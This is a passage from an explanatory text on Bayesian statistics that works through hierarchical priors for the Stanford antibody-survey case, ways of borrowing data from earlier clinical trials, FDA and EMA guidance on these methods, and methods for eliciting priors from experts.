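Sensitivity has a similar distribution with its own μ and σ. The survey counts as one more study, whose accuracy nobody measured directly. If σ is 0, all studies share one value, as pooling assumes. A larger σ lets the survey's accuracy differ more from that of the validation studies. The analyst needs a prior for σ, and Gelman and Carpenter tried half-normal priors (the positive half of a normal curve centred on 0) with two scales.

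| Treatment of accuracy, using the revised data | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|
| Same in every study (Bendavid and colleagues) | 0.7–1.8% |
| Varies, prior for σ with scale 0.3 | 0.1–2.1% |
| Varies, prior for σ with scale 1 | 0–16% |

The upper limit of 16% looks absurd when only 1.5% of the sample tested positive. It arises because three studies provide little information about how much sensitivity varies, so the weaker prior allows for the test having worked very badly in this survey. If the test detected only 10% of infections, a prevalence of 15% would produce 1.5% positive results. Gelman and Carpenter considered such a low sensitivity unrealistic and chose the stronger prior to express that knowledge. With a σ of 0.3, the sensitivity in a new study has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 78% and 87%.

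That prior is easier to defend for sensitivity than for specificity. The posterior median of σ for specificity was 0.72, although the prior gave values that high less than a 2% chance. The 13 studies evidently varied more than the prior allowed for, so the lower limit of 0.1% deserves little trust. Gelman and Carpenter note that a weaker prior would work for specificity, because there are enough studies to estimate its variation. The county's 956 confirmed cases by 1 April, about 0.05% of its population, are better evidence that prevalence was above zero.

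Gelman earlier obtained an interval of 0.3% to 2.4% in a blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020). Non-Bayesian methods also have difficulty when a test's accuracy is uncertain, so his changing answers do not by themselves show that Bayesian inference is arbitrary. Gelman and Carpenter cite a non-Bayesian analysis by Will Fithian that also could not rule out a prevalence of zero once specificity was allowed to vary. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) derives confidence intervals without priors and shows that they do not shrink to zero width as a survey grows, because the test's accuracy remains uncertain. When prevalence is low, researchers may gain more by testing additional people known to be uninfected than by enlarging the survey.

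The same uncertainty affects what a positive result means for an individual. If prevalence was 1.2% and specificity 99.5%, a randomly chosen resident who tested positive had about a 67% chance of having antibodies. But *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* found that, across the plausible values, this probability could be almost anything from 0% to 100%.

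### When adding detail lowers the estimate

Gelman and Carpenter also proposed letting prevalence vary with age, sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood, then weighting the groups by their share of the population. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *When Bayes goes bad*, describe an unexpected problem with this extension. In late 2020, researchers tested 4,799 blood donors in Melbourne for antibodies, and 77 were positive. Each time the statisticians added another characteristic to the model, the estimated prevalence fell. The estimate for the donors themselves fell in the same way, so weighting was not the cause.

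Simulations showed that much of the fall came from the priors. Each characteristic had a weak prior, but the combined effect of these priors on overall prevalence was not weak. With no characteristics in the model, the implied prior for overall prevalence was roughly flat. With five, it favoured values near the middle of the range over values near 0 or 1. This changed the estimated specificity, even though the validation data stayed the same. When few people test positive, a small change in specificity has a large effect on the corrected prevalence. In Melbourne, the corrected prevalence is about 1.3% at a specificity of 99.6%, but about 1.0% at 99.3%.

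The downward trend did not appear when Kuh and colleagues treated specificity as known, and it weakened when they estimated specificity from more samples than the Melbourne team's 800. Kuh and colleagues recommend building such models one layer at a time and checking each result.

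## Building a prior from earlier studies

Gelman and Carpenter could not assume that an antibody test was equally accurate in every study. Drug companies have a similar problem when they want to reuse results from old trials. Suppose 20 of 100 patients in an earlier trial relapsed, and a new trial will give the same drug to 40 patients. The earlier trial is relevant, but the new patients may be younger, sicker, or better cared for.

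If nothing had changed, the posterior from the first trial would simply become the prior for the second. Starting from a flat prior, that is Beta(21, 81). Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, give the matching formula for an average. If the earlier patients had an average outcome y_E with standard error s_E, the prior for the true average θ is

θ ~ Normal(y_E, s_E²)

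The posterior is the same whether we call the earlier results a prior or part of the data.

Giving earlier data full weight is a problem when the new patients turn out differently. If 20 of the 40 new patients relapse, a rate of 0.50, the posterior mean is only 41/142, or 0.29. The FDA guidance describes an extreme case, in which trials in children borrow data from adults. Without a discount, the adult results would often meet the usual criterion for success before any child had joined, and could outweigh whatever the children's results showed. Analysts therefore usually give earlier data less than full weight.

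### Power priors

The simplest discount raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior ∝ (likelihood of the earlier data)^a × starting prior

Weighting each earlier patient by a, with a flat starting prior and k₀ relapses among n₀ earlier patients, gives the prior Beta(1 + ak₀, 1 + a(n₀ − k₀)). With a = 0.5, each earlier patient counts as half a patient, and the earlier trial gives Beta(11, 41). After 20 relapses among 40 new patients, the posterior mean is 31/92, or about 0.34.

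A power prior is easy to explain, but it discounts the old results by the same amount whether the new results agree with them or contradict them. The formula also doesn't specify how to choose a.

### Hierarchical priors

When several earlier studies exist, the differences between them indicate how far a new study might differ. Gelman and Carpenter's hierarchical model for test accuracy carries over to the studies' reported averages y_j and true averages θ_j:

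y_j ~ Normal(θ_j, s_j²) for each earlier study j

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²) for every study, old or new

The forecast for the new study's true average, given the earlier results, is called the meta-analytic predictive prior:

p(θ_new | earlier data) = ∫∫ Normal(θ_new | μ, τ²) × p(μ, τ | earlier data) dμ dτ

If we knew τ and had a flat prior on μ, the variance of this forecast would be

τ² + 1 / Σ 1/(s_j² + τ²)

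The second term shrinks as studies accumulate, but the first does not. The variation between trials therefore limits how much we can learn about the next trial, however many we collect.

With one earlier study, the variance is s² + 2τ², the same as under a power prior with a = 1/(1 + 2τ²/s²). Choosing a is therefore equivalent to choosing τ, the amount by which studies differ. A single study provides no information about τ, and three or four provide very little, so τ needs its own prior.

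The hierarchical model depends on exchangeability between studies. The FDA guidance gives an example where assuming this would be wrong. If a cancer drug acts on a particular molecule, we expect it to work better in patients whose tumours have that molecule, so it matters which group a result comes from. The guidance suggests including the known difference in the model and treating only what remains as exchangeable.

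### Robust mixture priors

A mixture prior allows for the possibility that the earlier data don't apply at all:

prior = w × (prior from earlier data) + (1 − w) × (vague prior)

Here w is the probability, before the new trial, that the earlier data are applicable. The new results change it by Bayes' theorem:

new odds = w/(1 − w) × m₁/m₀

where m₁ and m₀ are the probabilities that the two component priors gave in advance to the results that occurred.

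Suppose a mixture prior puts a weight of 0.8 on Beta(20, 80), which is nearly the undiscounted prior from the earlier trial, and 0.2 on the flat prior Beta(1, 1), so the starting odds are 4 to 1. If 8 of 40 new patients relapse, the probability of that result is m₁ = 0.132 under Beta(20, 80) and m₀ = 1/41, or 0.024, under the flat prior. The ratio of 5.4 raises the odds to about 22 to 1, which gives Beta(20, 80) a weight of 0.96. If 20 of 40 relapse, m₁ is only 0.00023 and that weight falls to 0.04.

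| Relapses in 40 | New weight on earlier data | Mean, mixture prior | Mean, Beta(20, 80) alone | Mean, flat prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 14 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

A mixture prior borrows heavily from old results when they agree with the new ones and borrows little when they conflict. The first component is often a meta-analytic predictive prior, in which case statisticians call the mixture robust. The FDA guidance calls such methods dynamic, in contrast to the static power prior. It also mentions elastic priors, in which the analyst chooses a function that turns a measure of agreement into an amount of borrowing. The freedom to choose this function makes elastic priors flexible, but it also makes any particular function harder to justify.

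The choice of vague component affects how much weight the earlier data receive. With 16 relapses, replacing the flat prior by Beta(½, ½) raises that weight from 0.48 to 0.59. For an average, which has no natural limits, if the vague component is made wide enough, its probability is spread so thinly that the earlier data keep nearly all the weight even when they conflict with the new results.

### Effective sample size

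The effective sample size of a prior is the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. For a beta prior, it is the size of the imaginary earlier sample, so Beta(20, 80) has an effective sample size of 100. For a prior on an average outcome, it is the variance of individual patients' outcomes divided by the variance of the prior.

Suppose five earlier trials each had 100 patients, whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. If the trials' true averages are identical, the prior carries as much information as 500 patients. If the true averages differ with a standard deviation τ of 0.1, the hierarchical formula gives a prior variance of 0.014, which is an effective sample size of 71. If τ is 0.2, the effective sample size falls to 20. When τ is 0.1, even a thousand such trials would provide no more information than 100 patients.

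The FDA guidance warns that a prior's effective sample size can also exceed the number of real patients behind it when outcomes vary more in the new population than in the old one. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 in a study of 100 adults and 1.5 in children, the undiscounted adult data carry as much information as data from 225 children.

The effective sample size of a mixture prior is ambiguous. For the mixture in the table, averaging the components' sizes gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 2, or about 80 patients, but a beta distribution with the same mean and variance is worth only 5. The value also changes once results arrive. After 8 relapses in 40 patients, the posterior is about as narrow as if the prior had supplied 86 patients. After 20 relapses in 40, it is wider than it would have been with the flat prior, because a small chance remains that the earlier data were right. The FDA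 asks companies to report the effective sample size across the plausible range of outcomes and to recalculate it after the trial.

### Priors from thousands of trials

An analyst with only two or three relevant studies can look further afield for information about τ. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has collected the results of many thousands of trials. In 2012 Rebecca Turner and colleagues used nearly 15,000 meta-analyses from its reviews to find out how much trials of the same question usually differ. For treatment effects measured as log odds ratios, their general-purpose prior is

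log τ² ~ Normal(−2.56, 1.74²)

The prior's median for τ is about 0.28. At that value, the true odds ratio in roughly two thirds of trials is within a factor of 1.32 of the typical one. The prior is broad, with a central 95% interval for τ from about 0.05 to 1.5. Turner and colleagues also found that the variance between trials was, on average, about 17% as large for deaths from all causes as for other outcomes, so they offered separate priors for different kinds of outcome and treatment.

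Erik van Zwet, Simon Schwab and Stephen Senn applied the idea to the treatment effect itself in 2021. They divided each of more than 20,000 estimated effects from Cochrane reviews by its standard error. The result, z, is the true signal-to-noise ratio plus random noise with a variance of 1, so they could estimate the spread of the true ratios from the spread of the z values. If the z values had a variance of 3, noise would account for 1 and signal for 2, and an analyst with a normal prior centred on zero would multiply a new estimate by 2/3. Van Zwet and colleagues fitted a more flexible mixture of normal curves and estimated that the typical trial had only a 13% chance of detecting the true effect, and that a barely significant result exaggerates the effect by a factor of 1.7 on average.

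This prior rests on a great deal of evidence, and it counteracts a known tendency to overstate benefits. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of reference class. A new antibiotic trial belongs among all Cochrane trials, but also among antibiotic trials, which may succeed more often. Because the prior is set on the signal-to-noise ratio, the prior for the drug's effect also depends on the size of the trial. Quadrupling the trial's size halves the standard error, and so halves the spread of that prior, although the drug is the same. This makes sense only to the extent that researchers plan larger trials when they expect smaller effects.

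### Empirical Bayes and using the data twice

Estimating a prior from a collection of similar cases is called empirical Bayes. Often the collection is the very data under analysis. In the earlier example of five clinics, suppose one clinic is 2 units above the overall mean and the other four are each 0.5 below it. The variance of the reported averages is 5/4. Subtracting the error variance of 1 leaves an estimated τ² of 0.25, and each clinic's estimate moves towards the mean:

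estimate = overall mean + τ²/(τ² + 1) × (clinic's distance from the mean)

The factor is 0.2, so the high clinic's estimate is 0.4 above the mean instead of 2.

Critics object that this uses the data twice, because the high clinic's result helps create the prior and then updates it. In practice, the method leads to overconfidence because it treats 0.25 as the known value of τ², although five clinics give only a rough estimate of it.

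Leaving each clinic out of its own prior doesn't solve this. The other four clinics have identical results, so their estimated τ² is zero and the prior for the high clinic is a single point, 0.5 below the mean. The high clinic's own result would then have no effect on its estimate. Treating an estimated prior as certain is the more serious fault. A full hierarchical model avoids it by putting priors on μ and τ and using the data once, but the analyst must then justify those priors. With 20,000 trials the objection is much weaker, because no single trial noticeably affects the prior and the estimate is precise.

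### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's draft of January 2026 is not legally binding, but companies that want a drug approved have good reason to follow it. The FDA asks them to search for all the relevant evidence, and to set the criteria for including studies before the search begins. They should consider evidence that suggests the drug doesn't work, list any sources they left out and explain why. The FDA adds that deciding how to borrow before seeing the results of the trials in question can help.

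The company then has to argue that the evidence is relevant. Differences in patients, outcomes, measurement or other treatments make the evidence less relevant, and so does its age, because medical care changes. The FDA generally wants records of individual patients, which allow adjustment for these differences. It considers borrowing a comparison from a randomised trial safer than borrowing only the patients who received a placebo, because a difference between populations may affect both arms of a trial alike.

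Next, the company should decide how much to discount the earlier studies and simulate the trial under various degrees of prior-data conflict, where the results would be surprising if the prior were right. The simulations should include the case where the drug has no effect in the new population. The company should also plan to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors.

The most contested part concerns error rates. A conventional trial keeps the type I error rate, the chance that a useless drug appears to succeed, at 2.5% or below. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

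P(effect > a | data) > c

for a minimum worthwhile effect a and a required probability c. A company can choose c by simulation so that the type I error rate stays at 2.5%. The FDA considers this suitable for noninformative priors and for trials that use Bayesian methods mainly to change course partway through. But if the prior accurately summarises external evidence, the company and the FDA may agree to read the posterior directly, so that a probability of 0.98 means a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective. They could also set the threshold by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

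For a trial without the usual calibration, the FDA suggests calculating how often a declaration of success would be correct, averaged over a prior. The agency likens this to the predictive value of a diagnostic test. The company should repeat the calculation with pessimistic priors, since an optimistic prior would make almost any success look genuine.

### Why borrowing and error control conflict

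Suppose a trial gives a drug to 20 patients and a placebo to 20, and its analysis includes data from 10 placebo patients in an earlier trial at full weight. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and higher scores are better. The drug has no effect, but the trial counts as a success if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 0.975.

| Average of the 10 borrowed patients, relative to the true placebo average | Chance of a false success |
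|---|---|
| 0.5 lower | 6.9% |
| Equal | 1.8% |
| 0.5 higher | 0.3% |
| Varying by chance, as the model assumes | 2.5% |

If the borrowed patients did unusually badly, the drug looks good by comparison. Silvia Calderazzo and colleagues have proposed a way to limit this inflation while still borrowing. Friede and Röver, who use the same standard errors as this example, question how the inflation is calculated. The calculation holds both the true average and the borrowed results fixed and lets only the new data vary, which they argue contradicts the model. If the earlier patients might have been different, Friede and Röver would change the model, for instance by giving those patients their own average, rather than adjust the threshold for success.

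A different threshold doesn't fix a wrong model. But a regulator who reviews the plan already has the earlier results and cannot average over others that might have occurred. If the earlier results were unusually bad by chance, the risk for this trial is higher than 2.5%.

The statistician Annette Kopp-Schneider told a European Medicines Agency (EMA) meeting that, in problems that have a single most powerful conventional test, no borrowing method can make a trial more likely to detect a real effect without also raising the type I error rate. EMA summarised the meeting in *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025). A company that insists on the usual error rate in every circumstance therefore gives up the gain from the earlier data. The gain exists only for those who accept that the earlier patients resemble the new ones. The FDA guidance takes a similar view,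 and advises against measuring how much a trial borrows by how much its error rate rises.

Despite this reasoning, most Bayesian submissions that have succeeded so far were calibrated to control the type I error rate, according to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026).

### Rebyota and diabetes in children

Rebyota was a good candidate for borrowing because the earlier trial and the final one both compared the same product with a placebo in patients with recurrent *Clostridioides difficile* infection. Sahil Khanna and colleagues reported the final trial in 2022. After they aligned the data from the two trials to make them more nearly exchangeable, their hierarchical model estimated success rates of 70.6% with Rebyota and 57.5% with the placebo, and a probability of 0.991 that Rebyota was better. The original analysis had given 70.4% and 58.1%, so the alignment made little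 difference here.

The diabetes case required extrapolating further, from adults to children. The DINAMO trial tested two drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, in children and adolescents with type 2 diabetes. Because their blood sugar varied so much that the trial risked being too small, the investigators added a supplementary Bayesian analysis. They used adult data on how the response depends on the amount of drug in the body, adjusted for differences such as weight. Experts set the weights of a mixture prior, and the investigators limited its effective sample size so that it could not outweigh the children's results.

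| Drug | Conventional analysis | Estimated change in HbA1c with borrowing | Probability of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empagliflozin | Significant | −0.945 points | Over 0.999 |
| Linagliptin | Not significant | −0.514 points | 0.982 |

HbA1c measures average blood sugar, and effects on it are given in percentage points relative to placebo. For empagliflozin, the borrowed data only confirmed what the trial had found. For linagliptin, Lori Laffel and colleagues, who published the trial in 2023, had estimated a reduction of 0.34 points from the children alone, and borrowing made that estimate about 50% larger. Reading 0.982 as strong evidence also requires accepting the judgement about how closely children resemble adults.

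FDA reviewers accepted the adult data as relevant because the disease works similarly in adults and children, although it progresses differently. At the workshop, James Travis of the FDA noted that children given a placebo had also responded differently from adults, and said the hardest decision was how much to borrow from the adult data. Participants acknowledged that the models may not have fully captured some of the assumptions.

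Regulators have turned down other proposals, including one company's plan to estimate survival by sharing control patients between parallel trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They rejected this as a main analysis because the patients might differ in uncontrolled ways, including the treatments they received after their cancer progressed.

### Reactions to the draft, and the European position

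*Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that industry groups welcome the FDA's draft guidance but worry about its scope. The draft names children's medicine and rare diseases as the usual areas for informative priors and leaves others to be considered case by case. BIO, a biotechnology trade group, wants the FDA to treat Bayesian inference as a general framework and to clarify when it expects calibration. The American Association for Cancer Research makes a similar request about calibration (AACR, 2026). PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, fears that the paperwork could discourage even the use of noninformative priors, which have little outside information to justify.

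The American Academy of Pediatrics noted that adult data may suit a teenager, or a child who weighs more than 40 kg, much better than a toddler. A single discount on adult data for all children would therefore be too large for some patients and too small for others.

Statisticians also disagreed about how much the draft settles. Harrell (2026), in *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance*, welcomes it for introducing purely Bayesian measures of trial performance to the FDA. Witold (2026), in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, doubts that a company could plan a trial around the draft's single paragraph on weighing the consequences of wrong decisions. A reader replied that when people say the FDA rejected Bayesian methods, it often rejected only the borrowed data.

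The guidance was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The American Statistical Association's programme for a session that September, *FDA's CDER and CBER PDUFA VII Guidance on Use of Bayesian Methodology* (2026), and CITI Program's notice for an FDA webinar on 14 October, *Navigating the FDA Bayesian Draft Guidance*, both describe it as a draft.

European guidance is at an earlier stage. The EMA's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) mostly lists questions, such as which error rates could replace the usual one when a trial borrows data. The existing international guideline, from 1998, allows Bayesian methods when the reasons for them are clear and the conclusions are "sufficiently robust". The EMA plans to publish a draft of its own position in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028. Speakers at its workshop discussed a case in which the FDA had accepted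 a Bayesian result and the EMA had not.

The concept paper also notes that if a trial's published result already includes data from an earlier trial, a later meta-analysis that combines both will count the earlier patients twice.

### How much judgement remains

Analysts must decide which earlier studies are relevant, whether to adjust them and how heavily to discount them. The mixture example shows how much the discount can matter. With 16 relapses in 40, analysts using the same two trials would estimate a relapse rate of 0.38 if they gave the earlier data a starting weight of 0.5, 0.33 if they gave it 0.8, and 0.28 if they gave it 0.95.

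Fixing the weight in advance stops a company from picking whichever weight makes its drug look best, but the fixed weight can still be wrong. A dynamic method lets the new data revise the weight, but the analyst still chooses the starting weight and how quickly it falls.

A "tipping point" analysis, which the EMA mentions, finds the weight at which the conclusion would change. Suppose the drug is worth using only if the relapse rate is below 0.30. After 16 relapses in 40 patients, the estimate falls below 0.30 only if the starting weight was above 0.91. Doctors who know both groups of patients can then discuss whether that much confidence was reasonable, which is easier than debating the right weight in the abstract.

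Data from many past pairs of trials could show how often a weight of 0.91 would have been justified, but few comparable pairs exist for a new drug in an unusual population. The FDA therefore suggests that companies sometimes ask a panel of specialists to set the amount of borrowing through formal elicitation, and that they consult the agency first.

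## Eliciting a prior from experts

Elicitation is a structured way of turning experts' judgments into numbers. It can produce a whole prior or a weight for earlier data, as when a company asks specialists how far to trust an old trial. It may be the only option when nobody has recorded relevant data.

Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005), in *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions*, call an elicitation successful if the distribution faithfully represents the expert's opinion. By that standard, an elicitation can succeed even if the expert is badly wrong. People who use a prior to approve drugs or set safety limits also want it to be accurate, and much of the disagreement about methods comes from the difference between these two goals.

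### Four stages and a worked fit

Garthwaite and colleagues divide elicitation into setup, questioning, fitting and checking. Suppose an analyst wants a doctor's prior for θ, the prevalence of an infection in the doctor's town.

During setup, they agree on what θ means, for example whether it includes children and people without symptoms. The doctor does a practice exercise and reads a dossier of the evidence. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends a dossier because people rely too much on evidence that comes easily to mind, such as recent cases or their own research. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, the practitioners who overestimated pretest probabilities had to answer from memory.

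O'Hagan's questions start with a plausible range. The doctor says that θ is between 0.05 and 0.45. The analyst asks her to imagine a report that the prevalence is 0.47. If she would believe the report, her range is too narrow. She then gives a median of 0.20, the value that θ is equally likely to be above or below. Finally, she splits the range on each side of the median into two equally likely parts, which gives quartiles of 0.15 and 0.26.

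To fit a beta distribution, the analyst can start from two approximations. The middle half of a bell-shaped curve is about 1.35 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is about 0.11/1.35 = 0.081. The variance of a beta distribution with mean m is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so

a + b + 1 ≈ 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.081² ≈ 24

The median of a Beta(a, b) distribution is roughly (a − 1/3)/(a + b − 2/3), which puts a slightly below 5. Software then adjusts both parameters to match the three answers as closely as possible. Beta(5, 19) has a median of 0.200 and quartiles of 0.149 and 0.259. Its parameters sum to 24, so the doctor's opinion carries about as much weight as 24 observations. If 3 of 10 people then test positive, the posterior is Beta(8, 26), with a mean of 0.24.

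That effective sample size is very sensitive to the quartiles the doctor gives. If she had given 0.16 and 0.24, her opinion would have counted as about 45 observations by the same calculation, and few people can tell whether their lower quartile is 0.15 or 0.16.

In the checking stage, the analyst tells the doctor what the curve implies beyond her answers. Beta(5, 19) puts 95% of the probability between 0.07 and 0.39 and only 1% outside her plausible range. If she disagrees, they revise the answers or try another family of curves.

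Checking matters because different curves can fit the same answers. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows that an analyst can fit a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, to an expert whose beliefs actually follow a normal distribution. Suppose a doctor expects a drug to lower blood pressure by 10 points, with quartiles of 8 and 12. A normal curve with those quartiles gives a 0.04% chance that the drug doesn't lower blood pressure at all, while a Cauchy curve gives 6%. The doctor has to say which probability is closer to what she believes.

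### Asking about parameters or about outcomes

The doctor could answer because prevalence is easy to picture, but many parameters are not. In a logistic regression, a coefficient of 0.7 for smoking means that smoking roughly doubles the odds of disease, but few doctors think in log odds. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, contrast the weight of a star, which has a meaning outside any statistical model, with the thousands of parameters in a neural network, which have no individual interpretation.

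The alternative is to ask about things the expert could observe, such as how many of the next 20 patients will be infected, and derive the prior from the answers. The lecture notes *The prior distribution* (2009) describe this as generally preferable, and asking directly for the prior's parameters, here a and b, as the worst approach.

For a beta prior, two forecasts are enough. If p₁ is the doctor's probability that the next patient is infected, and p₂ is her probability for the following patient if the first one is, then

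a + b = (1 − p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)

A doctor with the prior Beta(5, 19) should put the chance that the next patient is infected at 20.8%, and at 24% after imagining one infected patient. Those answers imply a prior equivalent to 24 observations. But if her second answer is 23%, her prior appears equivalent to 36 observations, and if it is 25%, only 18. A larger imaginary sample makes the result less sensitive to small errors. After 5 imagined infections in 10 patients, her forecast should be 29%, and answers of 28% and 30% imply 31 and 22 observations.

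In 1983, Kathryn Chaloner and George Duncan proposed asking an expert for the most likely number of infections in a sample, and how much less likely the neighbouring numbers are. For 20 patients, our doctor should answer 3, and add that 2 is 0.86 times as likely and 4 is 0.97 times as likely. The question is about observable patients, but I doubt anyone could answer it so precisely.

Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, describe a trade-off between asking experts about outcomes and asking them about parameters. Experts understand questions about outcomes more easily, but their answers often constrain the prior weakly. Answers about parameters constrain it well if the expert understands the questions.

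### Overconfidence

When researchers ask people for 95% intervals and then look up the true values, far fewer than 95% of the values fall inside the intervals. O'Hagan reports a figure as low as 65% in some studies. If our doctor's stated 95% range were really a 65% range, her prior would have to be about twice as wide to reflect her actual uncertainty, and it would carry as much information as about 5 observations instead of 24.

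Some of this may come from the choice of questions. Researchers who ask about almanac facts, such as the lengths of rivers, may favour surprising values, which reasonable intervals will often miss. But Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 530 experts who answered 580 questions from their own fields. For about three quarters of the experts, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that their stated probabilities were accurate.

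An analyst's choice of question also matters. O'Hagan asked people on his courses to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a journey time that they were 95% confident of not exceeding, while others first gave one that they were almost sure of not exceeding. The answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. Both groups seem to have given a safe upper limit, so an analyst who treats the answer as an exact 95% bound overstates its precision. O'Hagan therefore prefers to ask for quartiles, which need only judgements of equal likelihood.

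Numbers in a question can also influence the answer. O'Hagan told about 180 people that 18.8 million people in England and Wales had given a religion other than Christian, or none, in the 2011 census. He then asked for the probabilities that more than 2 million and more than 8 million of them were Muslims. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities to both on average. The participants were not a random sample, but the pattern held across the ten courses with one exception.

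Splitting a category can also raise the probability people give it. When O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, people gave "less than 60" an average probability of 0.077. Others saw the same range as two categories and gave them 0.104 in total. He warns that the sample was small, but the result suggests a weakness in the popular method of placing counters in bins to draw a distribution, because the choice of bins may affect the shape.

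### Combining several experts

When there are several experts, the analyst can combine their distributions by a formula or ask the group to agree on a single distribution. The European Food Safety Authority recommended three protocols in 2014: the Sheffield protocol, a version of Delphi, and Cooke's method.

The Sheffield protocol comes from SHELF, a package of forms, software and advice by O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. O'Hagan's *SHELF* page dates the package's first version to 2008. Four to eight experts privately write down their own ranges, medians and quartiles. A facilitator then reveals the answers, and the experts discuss why they differ. Finally, the experts agree on what a "rational impartial observer" who had heard the whole discussion might believe, even if their own opinions still differ.

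O'Hagan used the protocol in July 2014, in a project for the UK Department of Health. Five experts judged how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice exercise and the evidence. In the afternoon, after the discussion, they judged that the observer would assign a probability of 0.2 to the rate rising by more than 4%. Only one of them had privately put that probability below 0.25. The experts had reasons for the lower figure, but the written record omitted them, and O'Hagan admits that a reader would rightly wonder whether the judgement was defensible.

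Discussion lets experts share what they know, but it also lets a senior or forceful person dominate, and groups that seek consensus can become overconfident. The observer is useful because it defines what the experts are supposed to agree on, but it doesn't remove these pressures, since the same experts decide what the observer would think.

The Delphi method avoids face-to-face pressure by keeping answers anonymous. Experts answer in two or more rounds, see a summary of everyone's judgements between rounds, and can revise their own. The analyst then combines the final distributions, often by averaging them. Experts have less discussion than they would face to face, and those who misunderstand get less help. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at this method failed because experts had not read or had not understood the emailed instructions.

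Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these questions or will soon know them. For each question, an expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is roughly the probability of results at least as bad as the expert's if their stated probabilities were right. Informativeness is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off usually get no weight.

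The accuracy score separates experts sharply. An expert whose 90% ranges are accurate has a 0.07 probability of missing at least 3 of 10 answers, but a 0.000009 probability of missing at least 7. If two equally informative experts missed 3 and 7 answers, a simple version of the score would give the first about 7,700 times the weight of the second. In practice, one expert often gets all the weight.

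Whatever the weights, averaging the experts' distributions gives a different result from averaging the endpoints of their ranges. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert considers likely. Averaging the distributions gives a wide range, about 0 to 11, that includes the values each expert considers likely. Cooke and colleagues call averaging endpoints a common and rather severe mistake.

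Another difficulty is that an average of experts' distributions may not represent anyone's opinion. O'Hagan counts this against Cooke's method and Delphi. The objection is serious if a prior has to be some person's belief, but much less serious if the aim is an accurate forecast.

### Do performance weights improve forecasts?

Weights will look good on the questions that determined them, so a fair test uses other questions, which statisticians call out-of-sample. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, review earlier tests by Robert Clemen and by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, and add their own.

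| Out-of-sample test | Studies | Performance weights against equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | Better in 9, not statistically significant |
| Lin and Cheng, first analysis | 28 | Significantly better |
| Lin and Cheng, second analysis | 40 | No significant difference |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | Better in 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | Better in 42 |

Clemen, and separately Lin and Cheng, removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the remaining questions and scored the forecast for the missing one. Colson and Cooke argue that this is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has a 0.8 chance of heads and another says 0.2. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weights, and the combined forecast is 0.5. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the forecast for the missing tail falls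 to 0.32. Removing one head likewise lowers the forecast for that head to 0.32. The procedure therefore gives performance weights a worse score because they are based on the other nine tosses.

The two later tests used about 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score them, repeating this for every possible split. Across the 49 studies, performance weights raised the combined score by a factor of 1.63 on average. The gain came from narrower distributions, while the average accuracy score was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

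For single best estimates, the typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.65 times the error from performance weights and 1.46 times the error from averaging their distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging distributions instead of medians, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others. They shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times, which should make no difference if good scores are luck. In 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce only two or three such panels.

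This is good evidence that experts differ in skill, but the case for weighting them is weaker than it looks from the result of 42 out of 49. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both later studies, and the combined score is the one his method uses to choose the weights. With ten questions, each split leaves only two for scoring. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, seven experts' weights swung between 0 and 1 depending on which questions were used to set them. All these tests compare forecasts of the answers to test questions, because the quantities that people wanted to know about rarely become known. O'Hagan concludes that nobody can say which of the three protocols is best.

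### Two experiences from practice

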